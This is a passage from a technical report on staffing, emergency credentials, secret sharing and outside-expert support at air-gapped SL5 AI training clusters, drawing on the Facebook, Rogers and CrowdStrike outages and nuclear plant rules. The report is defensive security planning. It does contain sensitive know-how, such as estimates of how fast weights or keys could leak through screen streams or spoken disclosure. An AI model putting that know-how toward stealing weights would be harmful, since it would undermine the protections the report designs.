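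A smaller operator could keep two generalists on every shift and four specialists during office hours only. That takes about fifteen people and still satisfies two-person integrity at night. But if a fault that the generalists cannot handle occurs at five on Friday afternoon, it goes unrepaired for 64 hours, until nine on Monday morning, unless a specialist travels in.

### Sickness, vacancies and overlapping faults

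Twenty people is a minimum that assumes nobody falls ill or resigns during the year. The table adds less favourable assumptions one at a time. The values are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with its own.

| Assumption added | Hours to cover per post | Hours worked per person | People for four posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned leave and training only | 8,760 | 1,750 | 20 |
| Eight days of sickness per person | 8,760 | 1,686 | 21 |
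| Half an hour of handover at each of two daily shift changes | 9,125 | 1,686 | 22 |
| One in ten leaves each year, and vetting and training a replacement takes nine months | 9,125 | 1,686 | 24 |

Even 24 people are only enough for an average year, and they don't cover someone calling in sick an hbefore a shift. If each person has a 4% chance of missing a shift at short notice, all four people on a shift will turn up 85% of the time. With two 12-hour shifts a day, about 110 shifts a year would lack at least one specialist. Fewer than two people would turn up only about once in five or six years, unless influenza or a snowstorm kept several away together. Sickness is therefore much more likely to leave a crew without a needed skill than to break two-person integrity, and the remedy is to keep a specialist of each kind on standby within driving distance.

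Overlapping faults are harder to plan for. By the earlier estimate, a 100,000-GPU cluster has about four faults a day that need a person. If each took 3.3 hours, the median manual recovery time on Lablup's cluster, two or more would be in progress about 11% of the time and three or more about 2%. A crew of four working in pairs can handle two faults at once, so for around 160 hours a year at least one fault would be waiting for a free pair.

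That result is sensitive to repair times, and a median doesn't show how long the longest repairs take. If repairs averaged eight hours, three or more faults would overlap 15% of the time. Specialisation makes overlaps somewhat worse, because two faults may need the same person. At 3.3 hours per repair, with faults divided evenly among the four specialisms, at least one specialist would have two faults at once about 3% of the time. These figures assume that faults arrive independently, but a storage failure or a bad firmware release gives everybody work on the same night. An operator cannot sensibly keep enough people on shift for that, so it needs a way to bring in more.

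### Vetting and the cost of an escort

The draft's vetting rules make it difficult to bring in more people. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the candidate and their references. Screening is repeated every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

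The obligations also grow with the level. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, SenL-4 staff must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Staff at the highest level are monitored intensively, and a warning sign can lead the company to suspend someone's access. A suspension leaves the same gap in a tight rota as a resignation, but the company gets no notice.

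Anyone below SenL-5, including the company's own SenL-4 staff, needs an escort who holds SenL-5. Bringing in an uncleared expert therefore takes a vetted person away from the repair to act as escort. Clearing the expert in advance avoids this and gives the repair another vetted person.

Suppose a storage failure stops the cluster on a Friday night and the manufacturer sends five engineers, none of them cleared. If two of the four people on shift must keep working on the cluster, only two can act as escorts. With one escort per visitor, three engineers have to wait outside. The draft sets no ratio, so one escort could perhaps watch all five at a single rack, but she also has to log everything they do and would probably miss something. Calling in off-duty staff would provide more escorts that night but leave the next day's shifts short. The number of SenL-5 holders therefore limits surge capacity,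 however many experts the manufacturer can send.

An operator could clear outside experts before anything breaks, perhaps two or three named people at each of its main suppliers, and invite them to drills. The draft partly provides for this by assigning Sensitivity Levels to external developers, and it mentions provisional access during vetting, with additional controls. The operator would have to rescreen these experts every 13 months, even if it never called them, and clear a replacement whenever a supplier moved one to another job.

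The number of SenL-5 holders should be limited, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit or coerce any of them. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. Clearing more people shortens outages but makes theft easier. A sensible compromise is to clear the outsiders who service the equipment most likely to cause a long outage and to escort the others.

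A private company may also be unable to vet people well enough. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main open questions, and in an appendix they also ask how to screen people who are not US citizens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for algorithmic insights to require vetting to government standards. They advise companies that may need those levels to plan their personnel programmes now. Some government help may be available. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed US defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, including help with personnel vetting.

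The same article reports that access controls on certain Anthropic models, which the Commerce Department lifted on 30 June, revived industry fears of a crackdown on foreign staff. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether. If most of an operator's storage specialists were foreign nationals, such an order could remove them from the rota overnight, whatever their Sensitivity Level.

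### Working from a secure remote office

Some of the staff who help can work outside the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues allow the SL5 Network to include distant offices, such as one in San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links. An engineer in such an office is inside the air gap, and the draft permits her to work on the network much as she could from a building next to the data centre.

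The main benefit is that several sites can share specialists. Five data centres with four specialist posts each need about a hundred people. If each site instead keeps two generalists on shift and all five share four specialists in one office, they need about seventy. Recruitment is also easier, because a company can put the office where engineers already live and build data centres where power is cheap.

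The office is expensive because it must be a Red Zone too. It needs an unbroken enclosure, interlocking doors, soundproofing, radio shielding and intrusion sensors, and it can have windows only where a safety code requires them. Two-person integrity also applies there, so an on-call engineer who comes in at night cannot start work until a second SenL-5 holder arrives. Microphones are banned at both ends of the link, so the engineers in the office and the crew beside the racks would presumably have to communicate in writing.

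The link may not be acceptable either. The draft leaves open whether long-distance connections can withstand a state attacker, even with the encryption devices it requires. It also calls for hardened, alarmed conduits for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even when the traffic is encrypted. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but would be very hard across several states. The draft does not make clear whether diagnostic output from an enclave still counts as enclave traffic once it has crossed into the wider network. If it does, the office would be much less useful for repairs.

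Even with a working link, the remote engineer is outside the Weight Enclave. She is still subject to its bans on interactive coding and unsigned tools, and its bandwidth cap prevents her from copying large amounts of memory over the network. A specialist inside one enclave cannot repair another, because the draft confines each enclave to a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Remote engineers also cannot make physical repairs, such as replacing a cable. If an encryption device fails and cuts the link, only the people in the building can respond, so each site needs at least two generalists and its own tools and procedures.

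### Two outages that locked out the repair crew

Facebook and the Canadian telephone company Rogers both relied on remote access and lost it when they needed it. Their outages show how well improvised on-site repair works.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a Facebook engineer issued a command intended to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the private network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

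Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, then made the outage worse. They ran in smaller facilities and were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, because that normally indicates a local fault. This time none of them could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew. They were still running, but computers elsewhere could not reach them to look up Facebook's addresses.

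Facebook had to send people to the data centres because its engineers could not reach them over the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate route for such emergencies. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they depended on the unreachable name servers.

Engineers took time to get in because the company had designed the buildings to keep intruders out. The routers and servers inside were also designed to be difficult to modify, even with physical access. Staff had to activate special access procedures before anyone could work on the machines, confirm the cause and restore the backbone. The company published no timings for these steps, so the share of the outage caused by building security, rather than travel and diagnosis, is unknown.

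Restarting was also risky, because power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers brought the load back gradually, using experience from "storm" drills in which Facebook deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook had never rehearsed the loss of the entire backbone. The company concluded that stronger everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is a reasonable judgement for a social network, and an SL5 operator makes the same trade-off with much stronger security.

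Rogers had a similar failure on 8 July 2022 and took much longer to understand it. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, traces the outage to 4:43 a.m., when staff deleted a filter from the configuration of some routers. Those routers then flooded the core routers with more data than they could process. The core crashed within minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

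The network that Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the same core, so remote staff lost access to it. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most employees also used Rogers for their phones and home internet, so managers struggled to assemble the emergency team. Staff reached the operations centre after 2 hours and 7 minutes. The company took nearly five hours to send out SIM cards from competing networks so that people at remote sites could talk to one another.

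Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. At first nobody had the error logs from the failed routers. Rogers had made several changes that night, and technicians concentrated on the core routers that had crashed instead of the routers that had flooded them. The equipment makers were not actively involved early on. Service returned gradually until seven the next morning, 26 hours after the change that caused the failure.

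In both cases the emergency route depended on the network that had failed. An isolated cluster's crew is already inside and doesn't have to travel, but its emergency systems can depend on the cluster's own network in the same way. Door controllers, badge readers, login servers and wired message systems should all keep working when that network is down. The crew should test this by switching the network off.

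Rogers is the more useful precedent for deciding how many people to employ, because it shows that having staff on site is not enough. After reaching the operations centre, staff needed roughly another 12 hours to find the fault. A crew inside an SL5 data centre would need local copies of the logs, a record of every recent change, and someone who knows the equipment as well as its manufacturer does, all of which the Rogers staff lacked. Xona Partners recommend limiting the number of changes in one maintenance period, which requires no extra staff. They also note that Rogers had not set its routers to return automatically to the previous configuration when an engineer loses contact after a change. It is unclear whether this setting would have prevented the outage, but it is an easy precaution for a site where nobody can log in from outside.

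### Minimum crews at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants offer a more deliberate model, because regulators assume that a small crew will face the beginning of an accident alone. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation requires plants to define each shift's emergency duties unambiguously, have enough staff at all times for the initial response, and be able to reinforce them in time. The NRC therefore counts both the shift and its reinforcements as the plant's emergency organisation.

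Guidance for nuclear plants specifies how many extra staff should arrive in an emergency and how soon. The public-comment draft of NRC and FEMA's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2* calls for three radiation protection technicians to join those on shift within 60 minutes, followed by three more. It also lists two communicators for the plant's technical support centre, one to deal with the NRC and one for outside response agencies. NRC and FEMA issued the final guidance, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness*, in December 2019. These figures do not cover a full crew. NRC slides on the revision proposed removing reactor operators, guards and the fire brigade from the staffing table because other rules already set their numbers.

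A cluster operator could use the same format, specifying how many people are on shift, how many more are available within an hour, and who has the sole job of keeping others informed. Rogers's experience shows the value of that last role. The company took almost four hours to warn the companies that route emergency calls, and explained the delay by saying that its operations centre had no connection. Xona Partners observed that the warning could have come from outside the operations centre.

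Nuclear regulators also found that many plants were counting the same people for two emergency jobs, a flaw that applies directly to the staffing calculation above. These plants had planned to use security guards as firefighters, Courthouse News reported when the NRC changed its rules. If a fire were part of an attack, the guards would have to fight the fire and repel the attackers at the same time. At two plants, real fires had overburdened the regular staff. The NRC then required plants to show that people on shift could carry out their emergency duties. In February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, it had already ordered the operators of all 104 commercial reactors to review their emergency staffing, according to the Federal Register (2011).

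The cluster crew of four relies on the same kind of double counting, because each specialist is also a colleague's second person and may have to act as an escort or approver. A worksheet by NEI (2011), the nuclear industry's trade association, can be used to check whether anyone is needed in two roles at once. It lists each task, the position that performs it and when it happens, in five-minute steps over the first 90 minutes of an emergency.

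The method exposes problems quickly when applied to a cluster. Suppose coolant starts leaking at two in the morning while a supplier's technician is replacing a switch. The hardware specialist has to cut power to the affected racks. The network specialist is escorting the technician and has to take him out. The training specialist wants to save a checkpoint before more servers fail, and needs a second approver. The security specialist is free to approve it, but within ten minutes she must also meet the fire crew at the door and escort them in, and neither job can wait. The operator can add a fifth post, which requires five more people, or change the plan, for instance by having the software save the checkpoint automatically when it detects a leak.

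Federal rules also specify which emergency scenarios nuclear plants must rehearse and how often, as set out in the NRC's *RG 1.101*. No equivalent exists for AI clusters, but staff may soon have somewhere to practise. The team behind the SL5 draft is building prototype SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme. A prototype would be a good place to time passing five visitors through a vestibule or replacing an encryption device.

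The comparison with nuclear plants is imperfect. A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and an accident can harm people miles away. A training cluster can usually stop safely, and an ordinary stoppage mainly costs its owner money, so there is less reason to set its crew size by law. However, a nuclear shift can telephone its headquarters, the regulator and the reactor's manufacturer, while an SL5 crew first has to leave the Red Zone. Reinforcements can realistically arrive within an hour only if enough SenL-5 holders live nearby. The nuclear figures may also change. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations under an executive order.

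### Decisions the shift takes alone

A crew with enough people and the right skills can still lose hours waiting for permission. A crew of two has to stop work and leave the Red Zone to telephone a manager. In a crew of four, one person can stay outside to handle communication while the other three keep working, but the manager still has to rely on a description of the problem without seeing a screen. Managers at headquarters therefore respond more slowly than usual and know less about the problem than the crew does.

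The shift should decide alone when waiting would do more damage than a mistake, or when it could easily undo the mistake. People outside the shift should make any decision that could permanently expose the weights, even if the cluster stands idle in the meantime. The suggested division below follows these principles.

| Decision | Who takes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace servers, restart from a checkpoint, return to earlier signed code | The shift | Happens often and is easy to reverse |
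| Run signed diagnostics that change nothing | The shift | Reviewers have already approved the programs |
| Cut power, leave the building, admit fire or ambulance crews | Anyone on shift | Minutes matter |
| Disconnect the link to another site | The shift | Staff can reconnect it later, but cannot recall stolen data |
| Call in staff, cleared experts and spare parts | Shift leader, up to a spending limit | Travel takes longer than anything else |
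| Warn headquarters, other sites and authorities | The communicator | Engineers should not have to stop work |
| Discard training progress | Shift leader up to a fixed limit, then headquarters | The cost is large but known |
| Delete the last good checkpoint, grant someone new access | Headquarters together with the shift | Hard to reverse, and rarely urgent |
| Release memory copies or open an outside connection | Headquarters | May expose the weights for good |

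The shift also needs authority to halt training. Some of the shift's decisions conflict with the SL5 draft as written. The draft's escort rule has no exception for firefighters or paramedics, so an operator should decide beforehand that they may enter at once, with staff accompanying them as far as safety allows. Restarting from a checkpoint may need dual authorisation, with a SenL-5 custodian as one of the approvers. A shift staffed entirely by SenL-5 holders can give both approvals if the company has made them custodians. If only a few senior daytime staff are custodians, every restart at night has to wait for one of them.

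Limits on the shift leader's authority work best as numbers. At $2 per GPU-hour, losing six hours of progress on 100,000 GPUs costs $1.2 million. A company could authorise the shift leader to discard that much without asking, which would cover most returns to an earlier checkpoint. It should also name a deputy and specify what happens when headquarters does not answer. For example, after 30 minutes the shift leader might be allowed to discard up to a day's progress, but still not to open a connection. Managers should take part in the drills too, because a shift leader who has never seen the company accept a million-dollar decision made overnight will probably telephone headquarters before acting.

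## Break-glass access inside the boundary

A shift leader with the authority to restart training still needs a way to log in. Suppose the security certificate on a Weight Enclave's login server expires. The server rejects everybody, including the people who could renew the certificate, and the software that collects approvals requires the same login. The crew needs break-glass access, which means emergency credentials that bypass the normal approval process. Staff keep these credentials sealed, log every use and revoke them afterwards.

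Break-glass access does not require remote access, although commercial guidance sometimes combines them. Microsoft's advice on Entra ID, a login service for organisations, offers the option of a personal emergency account for each administrator, partly so that they can use it remotely. In an isolated cluster, the person with the credential is already in the Red Zone and types at a wired console, so nothing crosses the boundary. The operator can restrict the credential to that console, so a stolen copy is useless to anyone outside. Physical keys that open a network link carry a much larger risk and should be kept in a different safe.

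The closest official rule is the "audited override" entry in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, the catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on. It lets named roles override automatic access controls under conditions the organisation defines, such as a threat to human life or to a critical mission. The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, supplements the catalogue's entry on dual authorisation but not this one, so for now an SL5 operator has to write its own conditions.

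### One credential from creation to review

The expired certificate can serve as an example. The time limits below are illustrative.

Months before the failure, two security staff create an administrator account on the login server and register a hardware security key for it. The key is a small device that proves its identity cryptographically, and the server accepts it without checking the certificate or contacting any other machine. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, with a sign-in method that administrators do not use every day. The credentials must not expire through disuse, so any program that deletes idle accounts has to skip the emergency accounts.

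Microsoft also advises storing the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. Sealing them in numbered tamper-evident bags would show whether anyone had opened them. The safes need mechanical locks, since an electronic lock that depends on the login server would stay shut when that server is unavailable. Staff change the combinations regularly and whenever someone who knows them leaves.

The trigger should be something two tired people can check without debate, such as normal login failing at two consoles for ten minutes. A slow approver is not a valid trigger. Each safe has two locks, and the shift leader and the security specialist know one combination each, so neither can open it alone. They inform headquarters but do not wait for its consent, because asking would mean sending someone out of the Red Zone.

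At the console, one person types while the other follows the runbook and can stop the work. They renew the certificate and check that ordinary logins work again. Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators whenever a break-glass account is used, and suggests email and text messages. Nobody in a Red Zone has a mobile phone, so the alert has to go over the wired network to another SL5 office, or sound an alarm at the guard desk. A separate recorder stores every command. The pair also write times and actions on paper, in case the recorder has failed too.

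The session closes after an hour unless both people renew it. The console times the session with its own clock because the network's time server may also be down. Once ordinary logins work again, the pair revoke the key they used. The site then relies on the second sealed key until security staff replace the first, which they should do within a day.

People who were not on shift then review the use of the credential. Under Microsoft's guidance, they determine whether it was a planned drill, a real emergency in which no administrator could use a regular account, or misuse. They compare the recorded commands with the credential's purpose. Microsoft gives no figures on how often such reviews uncover misuse, so an operator has to learn mainly from its own record. Opening the safe three times in a quarter would suggest that the login system is unreliable or that staff use the safe as a shortcut.

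### Emergency accounts that stop working

An unused credential can stop working without anybody noticing. Microsoft recommends testing emergency credentials at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Testers should sign in, carry out an administrative task, confirm that the alert fires and update the list of authorised people. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a workshop guide, warns that organisations that skip these tests may discover in a crisis that their credentials have expired. It also recommends replacing credentials every 90 days. This is compatible with the rule against expiry, because staff replace the credential on a schedule and the system never disables it automatically.

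A change in login rules can make an emergency account unusable, just as an expiry date can. From 15 October 2024, Microsoft required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity) for its main administration portals. The security consultancy NVISO (2024) noted that this applied to emergency accounts, and Optiv, another consultancy, warned that they might stop working unless their owners updated the sign-in method. The workshop guide still advises exempting at least one emergency account from multi-factor authentication, which conflicts with Microsoft's requirement.

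These are warnings, not measured failure rates, but the same thing could easily happen in an isolated cluster when its own security team tightens the login rules. Testing both credentials on the day of the change would catch it. If staff also stagger the routine tests, checking one credential at the start of each 90-day cycle and the other halfway through, a change that breaks both can go unnoticed for at most 45 days.

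### Dual authorisation and secret sharing

In the example, two people had to open the safe, but then a single key was enough to log in. An operator can also build the two-person rule into the login. Thiergart and colleagues allow operators to do this with either an approval workflow or a cryptographic mechanism that splits a secret among several people.

In an approval workflow, one person requests a command, another approves it, and software runs it. This is convenient for daily work, but nobody can approve anything if the software is down. An intruder who controls the software can also forge the approval.

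Secret sharing works without approval software. It divides a credential into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a two-out-of-five rule, it uses a straight line whose starting height is the secret, say 40. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 7, and calculates the line's height one to five steps from the start. The five holders receive 47, 54, 61, 68 and 75.

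If holders 2 and 5 meet, they can work out that the line rises by 21 over three steps, or 7 per step. Going back two steps from holder 2's value of 54 gives the secret, 40. Holder 2 alone knows only one point, and a line through it could start anywhere. A rule of three out of five uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher values of *k* use more complicated curves. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, which prevents a holder from ruling out any value of the secret.

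The credential is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because it then exists in full on one machine, and anyone who copies it can use it alone. The holders should combine shares on a dedicated device with no network connection and replace the credential afterwards. Holders can also lose shares, and under a three-of-five rule the credential can be recovered after the loss of two shares but not three.

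### Choosing how many holders must agree

Suppose five people hold shares and live near the site. An operator can reach each of them within 30 minutes with probability *p* = 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least *k* of *n* holders is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. A rule of two out of five fails if the operator reaches nobody (0.2⁵ = 0.00032) or exactly one person (5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0064). These add up to 0.0067, so the rule succeeds 99.3% of the time.

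The table compares three rules. The third column gives the results if a storm or telephone outage makes everyone unreachable in 5% of emergencies. Each holder's chance of being reachable in the other 95% is raised to 84.2%, so that the overall chance is still 80%. The last column gives the results if each holder has an independent 1% chance of working for an attacker.

| Holders required | Success if independent | Success with a shared outage | Chance that enough holders are corrupt |
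|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 94.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 40.2% | 1 in 10 billion |

The shared outage does the most damage to the two-out-of-five rule, which had looked safest. The rule's failure rate rises nearly eightfold, from 0.7% to 5.3%. The five-out-of-five rule fails less often, because the holders now tend to be unavailable on the same nights, but it remains useless for emergencies.

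The 5% figure is invented, and the true one could be higher because the same storm may cause the emergency and bring down the telephones. Rogers had this problem when its network failed, because most of its staff relied on that network for their own phones. Microsoft lists mobile network failures among the reasons for having emergency accounts, and recommends that any device needed for sign-in have two network paths that cannot fail together.

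Lowering *k* from three to two raises availability by about five percentage points if holders are independent, but makes a corrupt group about a hundred times as likely. With a shared outage, the gain shrinks to less than three points. The corruption figures also assume independence, which is doubtful because one foreign intelligence service could recruit several holders. NIST suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties to make collusion harder.

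A better arrangement for an isolated site may be to keep two of the five shares with whoever is on shift and require three. The shift then has to reach only one of the three outside holders, which it can do 99.2% of the time if the holders' availability is independent. This nearly matches the availability of two out of five while still requiring a third person. However, everyone who works a shift can access a share. The arrangement also depends on the telephone, so the crew needs enough shares on site for any task that cannot wait.

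### When waiting for a second approval is dangerous

Requiring a second approver protects against sabotage but can delay the response to an emergency such as a fire. Official advice on this used to be more direct. STIG Viewer (2012), a website that mirrors US military security guidance, carries a rule against using dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, because getting the second approval can take too long. In an older version of its entry, copied by the security company Tenable, NIST stated that organisations do not require dual authorisation in such cases. In the current revision, NIST only asks organisations to consider the risk, so each operator has to decide how to handle it.

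The simplest design lets one person stop the cluster but requires two to restart it. A stop rarely exposes the weights, and staff can reverse it, whereas a restart could run altered code on the weights. A malicious employee could idle the cluster this way, but the lost computing time is acceptable because the same design lets one person cut power at once when coolant reaches a live rack. The stop command should not be able to delete anything, and whoever uses it should have to explain why to a reviewer the same day.

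Another design lets one person act immediately, but the system undoes the action unless a second person confirms it within 15 minutes. This suits disconnecting a link to another site, but it would be dangerous for releasing data, because nobody can undo a release.

The crew could also approve some actions in advance. At the start of a shift, two people might authorise a return to yesterday's signed code, so that either can carry it out alone if the run goes wrong. The approval should lapse when the shift ends and cover very few commands, since it gives one person more power for the whole shift.

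### Recovery keys inside the failed system

A circular dependency exists when the tool for repairing a system needs that system to be working. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed how this can affect recovery credentials. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update to its Windows security software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, and the update made computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines.

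The repair only required restarting the machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and deleting one file. However, many machines used BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, which requires a 48-character recovery key before it allows safe mode. Under the instructions in CrowdStrike's *CS BitLocker recovery in Active Directory* (2024), administrators look up the key in Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and computers. This lookup needs a working directory server, which also runs Windows and so could be down for the same reason.

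TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that some organisations could not readily get their keys because of the outage itself. University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) reports that many administrators had no access to keys, and that some could only wipe the machine and start again. The university's researchers got into safe mode without a key by starting computers from a USB drive and rewriting boot settings that BitLocker does not check. The data stayed encrypted. CrowdStrike published an experimental procedure for missing keys on 20 July.

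An SL5 site's defences should stop anyone from starting a server with an unapproved USB drive, so the site cannot count on a trick like that and needs to have the keys. Grant Thornton Australia, an accounting firm, had hundreds of crashed PCs and more than 100 crashed servers, but it could still access its keys. An engineer there remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard while starting up, so he bought one and scanned the keys in. The firm was running again within a few hours, according to TechSpot.

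Even with keys, the work was slow where staff had to visit each machine. *How a university IT team handled the CrowdStrike chaos, machine by machine* (Hurley, 2024) describes an engineering college at the University of Illinois that had 2,464 affected machines at eight on Friday morning. The college sent many of its 45 to 50 available IT staff around the campus. Helpers on the telephone could not take over a crashed computer, so they talked its user through the restart, often after looking up a key. By the following Tuesday, 530 machines still needed repair. In IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams?* (2025), the college's IT manager admits his team took time to organise itself at the start. It has since defined incident roles, a chain of command and a single contact for announcements.

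CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors across all customers were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, leaving a shortfall close to the normal weekly variation. CrowdStrike had introduced automated repairs by then, so the figures do not show how long manual repair alone would have taken.

A large training cluster would have a worse version of the Illinois problem. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If a pair of staff took three minutes to unlock each one, two pairs working around the clock would need 13 days. The site therefore needs a way to unlock servers in bulk, such as a spare key server that staff keep switched off. The spare should run a different operating system from the main key server, because otherwise the same faulty update could disable both once staff switched the spare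 on and updated it. Printed barcodes in a safe are a sensible last resort for the few machines that everything else depends on. They should be kept in a different room from the disks they unlock, since a thief needs both.

Approval rules can be circular as well. Microsoft describes an organisation in which every administrator needs approval to use their powers but no approver is active, so all of them are locked out. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025), a guide to separate networks for managing equipment, advises that management traffic should never cross the devices it controls, but it also recommends checking remote logins against a central directory such as Active Directory. If that directory fails, engineers without a local account may lose access to the management network they need to repair the directory.

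An operator can find most of these loops by listing everything that must be working at each step of each emergency procedure: the door, the safe, the console, the login check, the clock, the runbook and the recorder. Staff can then switch off the main login server during a drill and try to recover it using only what is in the safe.

### Powers to leave out

The wrong person may obtain even a well-guarded emergency credential, so it should grant as little access as possible beyond what the repair requires. Someone with full administrator rights can usually rewrite access rules in software, so the most important limits need to be enforced by hardware that no login can change.

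| Power to exclude | Reason | Possible enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Send weights out of the enclave | Nobody can recall stolen weights | A bandwidth cap fixed in hardware, with no command to raise it |
| Read the keys that encrypt the weights | Keys are small enough to pass through the bandwidth cap | A chip that uses the keys internally and never releases them |
| Pause or erase logs | Reviewers could not reconstruct what happened | A data diode to a recorder that the cluster cannot control |
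| Sign new programs | An intruder could leave approved malware behind | A signing device outside the enclave with its own approvers |
| Create lasting accounts | Access would outlive the emergency | An account list that servers reload from read-only storage |

Thiergart and colleagues intend the bandwidth cap to hold even if other security measures fail, such as when an intruder obtains an emergency credential. The log recorder can sit inside the Red Zone, so its diode does not weaken the outer boundary. The crew should have a copy of recent logs to read during a repair, but no access to the original.

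The draft also calls for accelerators that decrypt weights only inside the chip and can deny access to the server that houses them. With such hardware, someone with full control of a server could restart it without being able to read the weights. Current products fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the server's main processor. Commercial security designs also exclude physical attacks, which the holder of a break-glass credential could attempt while standing next to the machine. For now, an operator should assume that full administrator control of a server could expose the weights. The key in the safe should therefore cover only narrow tasks, such as renewing a certificate or restarting the login server, and anything broader should require at least three holders.

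## Advice from outside experts without a return path

Emergency credentials let the crew log in, but the crew may not know how to fix the fault. The person who best understands a failed switch often works for its manufacturer and cannot connect to an isolated cluster. That expert can still help if someone on site describes the fault, tries the expert's suggestions and reports the results. Industrial plants have worked this way since at least 2013, but their outside experts can usually watch the screen, which an AI cluster may not be able to allow.

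### Watching a screen without touching it

Suppose a turbine at a power station starts to vibrate. A site engineer phones the manufacturer and turns on screen mirroring at one workstation. Software sends video of the display out through a data diode to a web server, where the manufacturer's expert watches the readings and the mouse movements. She suggests a test by phone. The site engineer decides whether to run it and does all the typing. The expert sees the result immediately and can use it to choose her next question.

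The manufacturer Waterfall Security Solutions describes a product for sessions like this on its page *Access my OT networks, safely*, in which site engineers ask questions and take notes before accepting advice. In *Unidirectional Security Gateways*, a talk from the same company, Ginter (2013) adds that the vendor checks that site staff make the change correctly, while site staff check what the vendor asks for. Bailey (2017), in *Defending ICS Perimeters with Unidirectional Gateways*, shows the product on offshore platforms and in refineries. Video from a competing product, described in OPSWAT's *NetWall Screen View*, can cross a diode because it is sent by a protocol that needs no acknowledgement from the receiver.

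These pages are good evidence of what the equipment does, but their claims about security are advertising. None of the pages reports how often a session fixes the fault or the advice goes wrong.

The precedent also comes from a setting with a different threat. A power station loses little if an outsider sees its turbine readings, but an intruder who controlled a cluster's workstation could hide data in the outgoing video. At an assumed video rate of 1 megabit per second, stealing a trillion-byte model would take about 93 days of continuous viewing, so an hour's session poses little threat to the weights. But a single frame can show an encryption key. The workstation should therefore have no access to keys, and a timer should end the stream.

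The SL5 draft's air gap rules out any stream to a manufacturer. A specialist in a remote office on the SL5 Network could in principle receive one from a Weight Enclave, but the stream's 1 megabit per second is four times the outbound cap estimated earlier. If the enclave sent the characters on the screen instead of a picture, each full screen would take about 15 kilobits, and the cap would allow some 16 screens a second. A filter can also search text for anything that looks like a key.

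### How much to tell the expert

The crew should start with the smallest release that might answer the expert's question. The sizes and approvers below are suggestions.

| Release | Rough size | What an expert can diagnose | What could leak | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken summary | Under 1 kilobyte | Known faults with distinctive symptoms | The cluster's size and layout | Shift leader |
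| Error codes and counters | A few kilobytes | The failing component, and bugs already listed for that version | Equipment models and firmware versions, which help an attacker choose a weakness | Shift leader, from a list that security staff approved earlier |
| Reviewed log extract | 10 to 100 kilobytes | Faults that depend on the order of events | Server names, passwords, fragments of training data | Two reviewers, including a custodian if the log comes from a Weight Enclave |
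| Screen stream | 450 megabytes an hour | Faults whose signs the crew has overlooked | Anything that appears on the screen | Site security manager, before the session |
| Crash dump with memory | Hundreds of gigabytes | Software errors that depend on the data in memory | Weights, keys and training data | Headquarters |

Even a small release can be unsafe. A 256-bit key is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, and a dishonest employee could read it out over the phone in about a minute. The releases in the first two rows are safer because a person can understand everything in them before they leave. Nobody can check a screen stream that way, so the approval has to cover the workstation and the programs it may display, and anyone on shift should be able to cut the feed.

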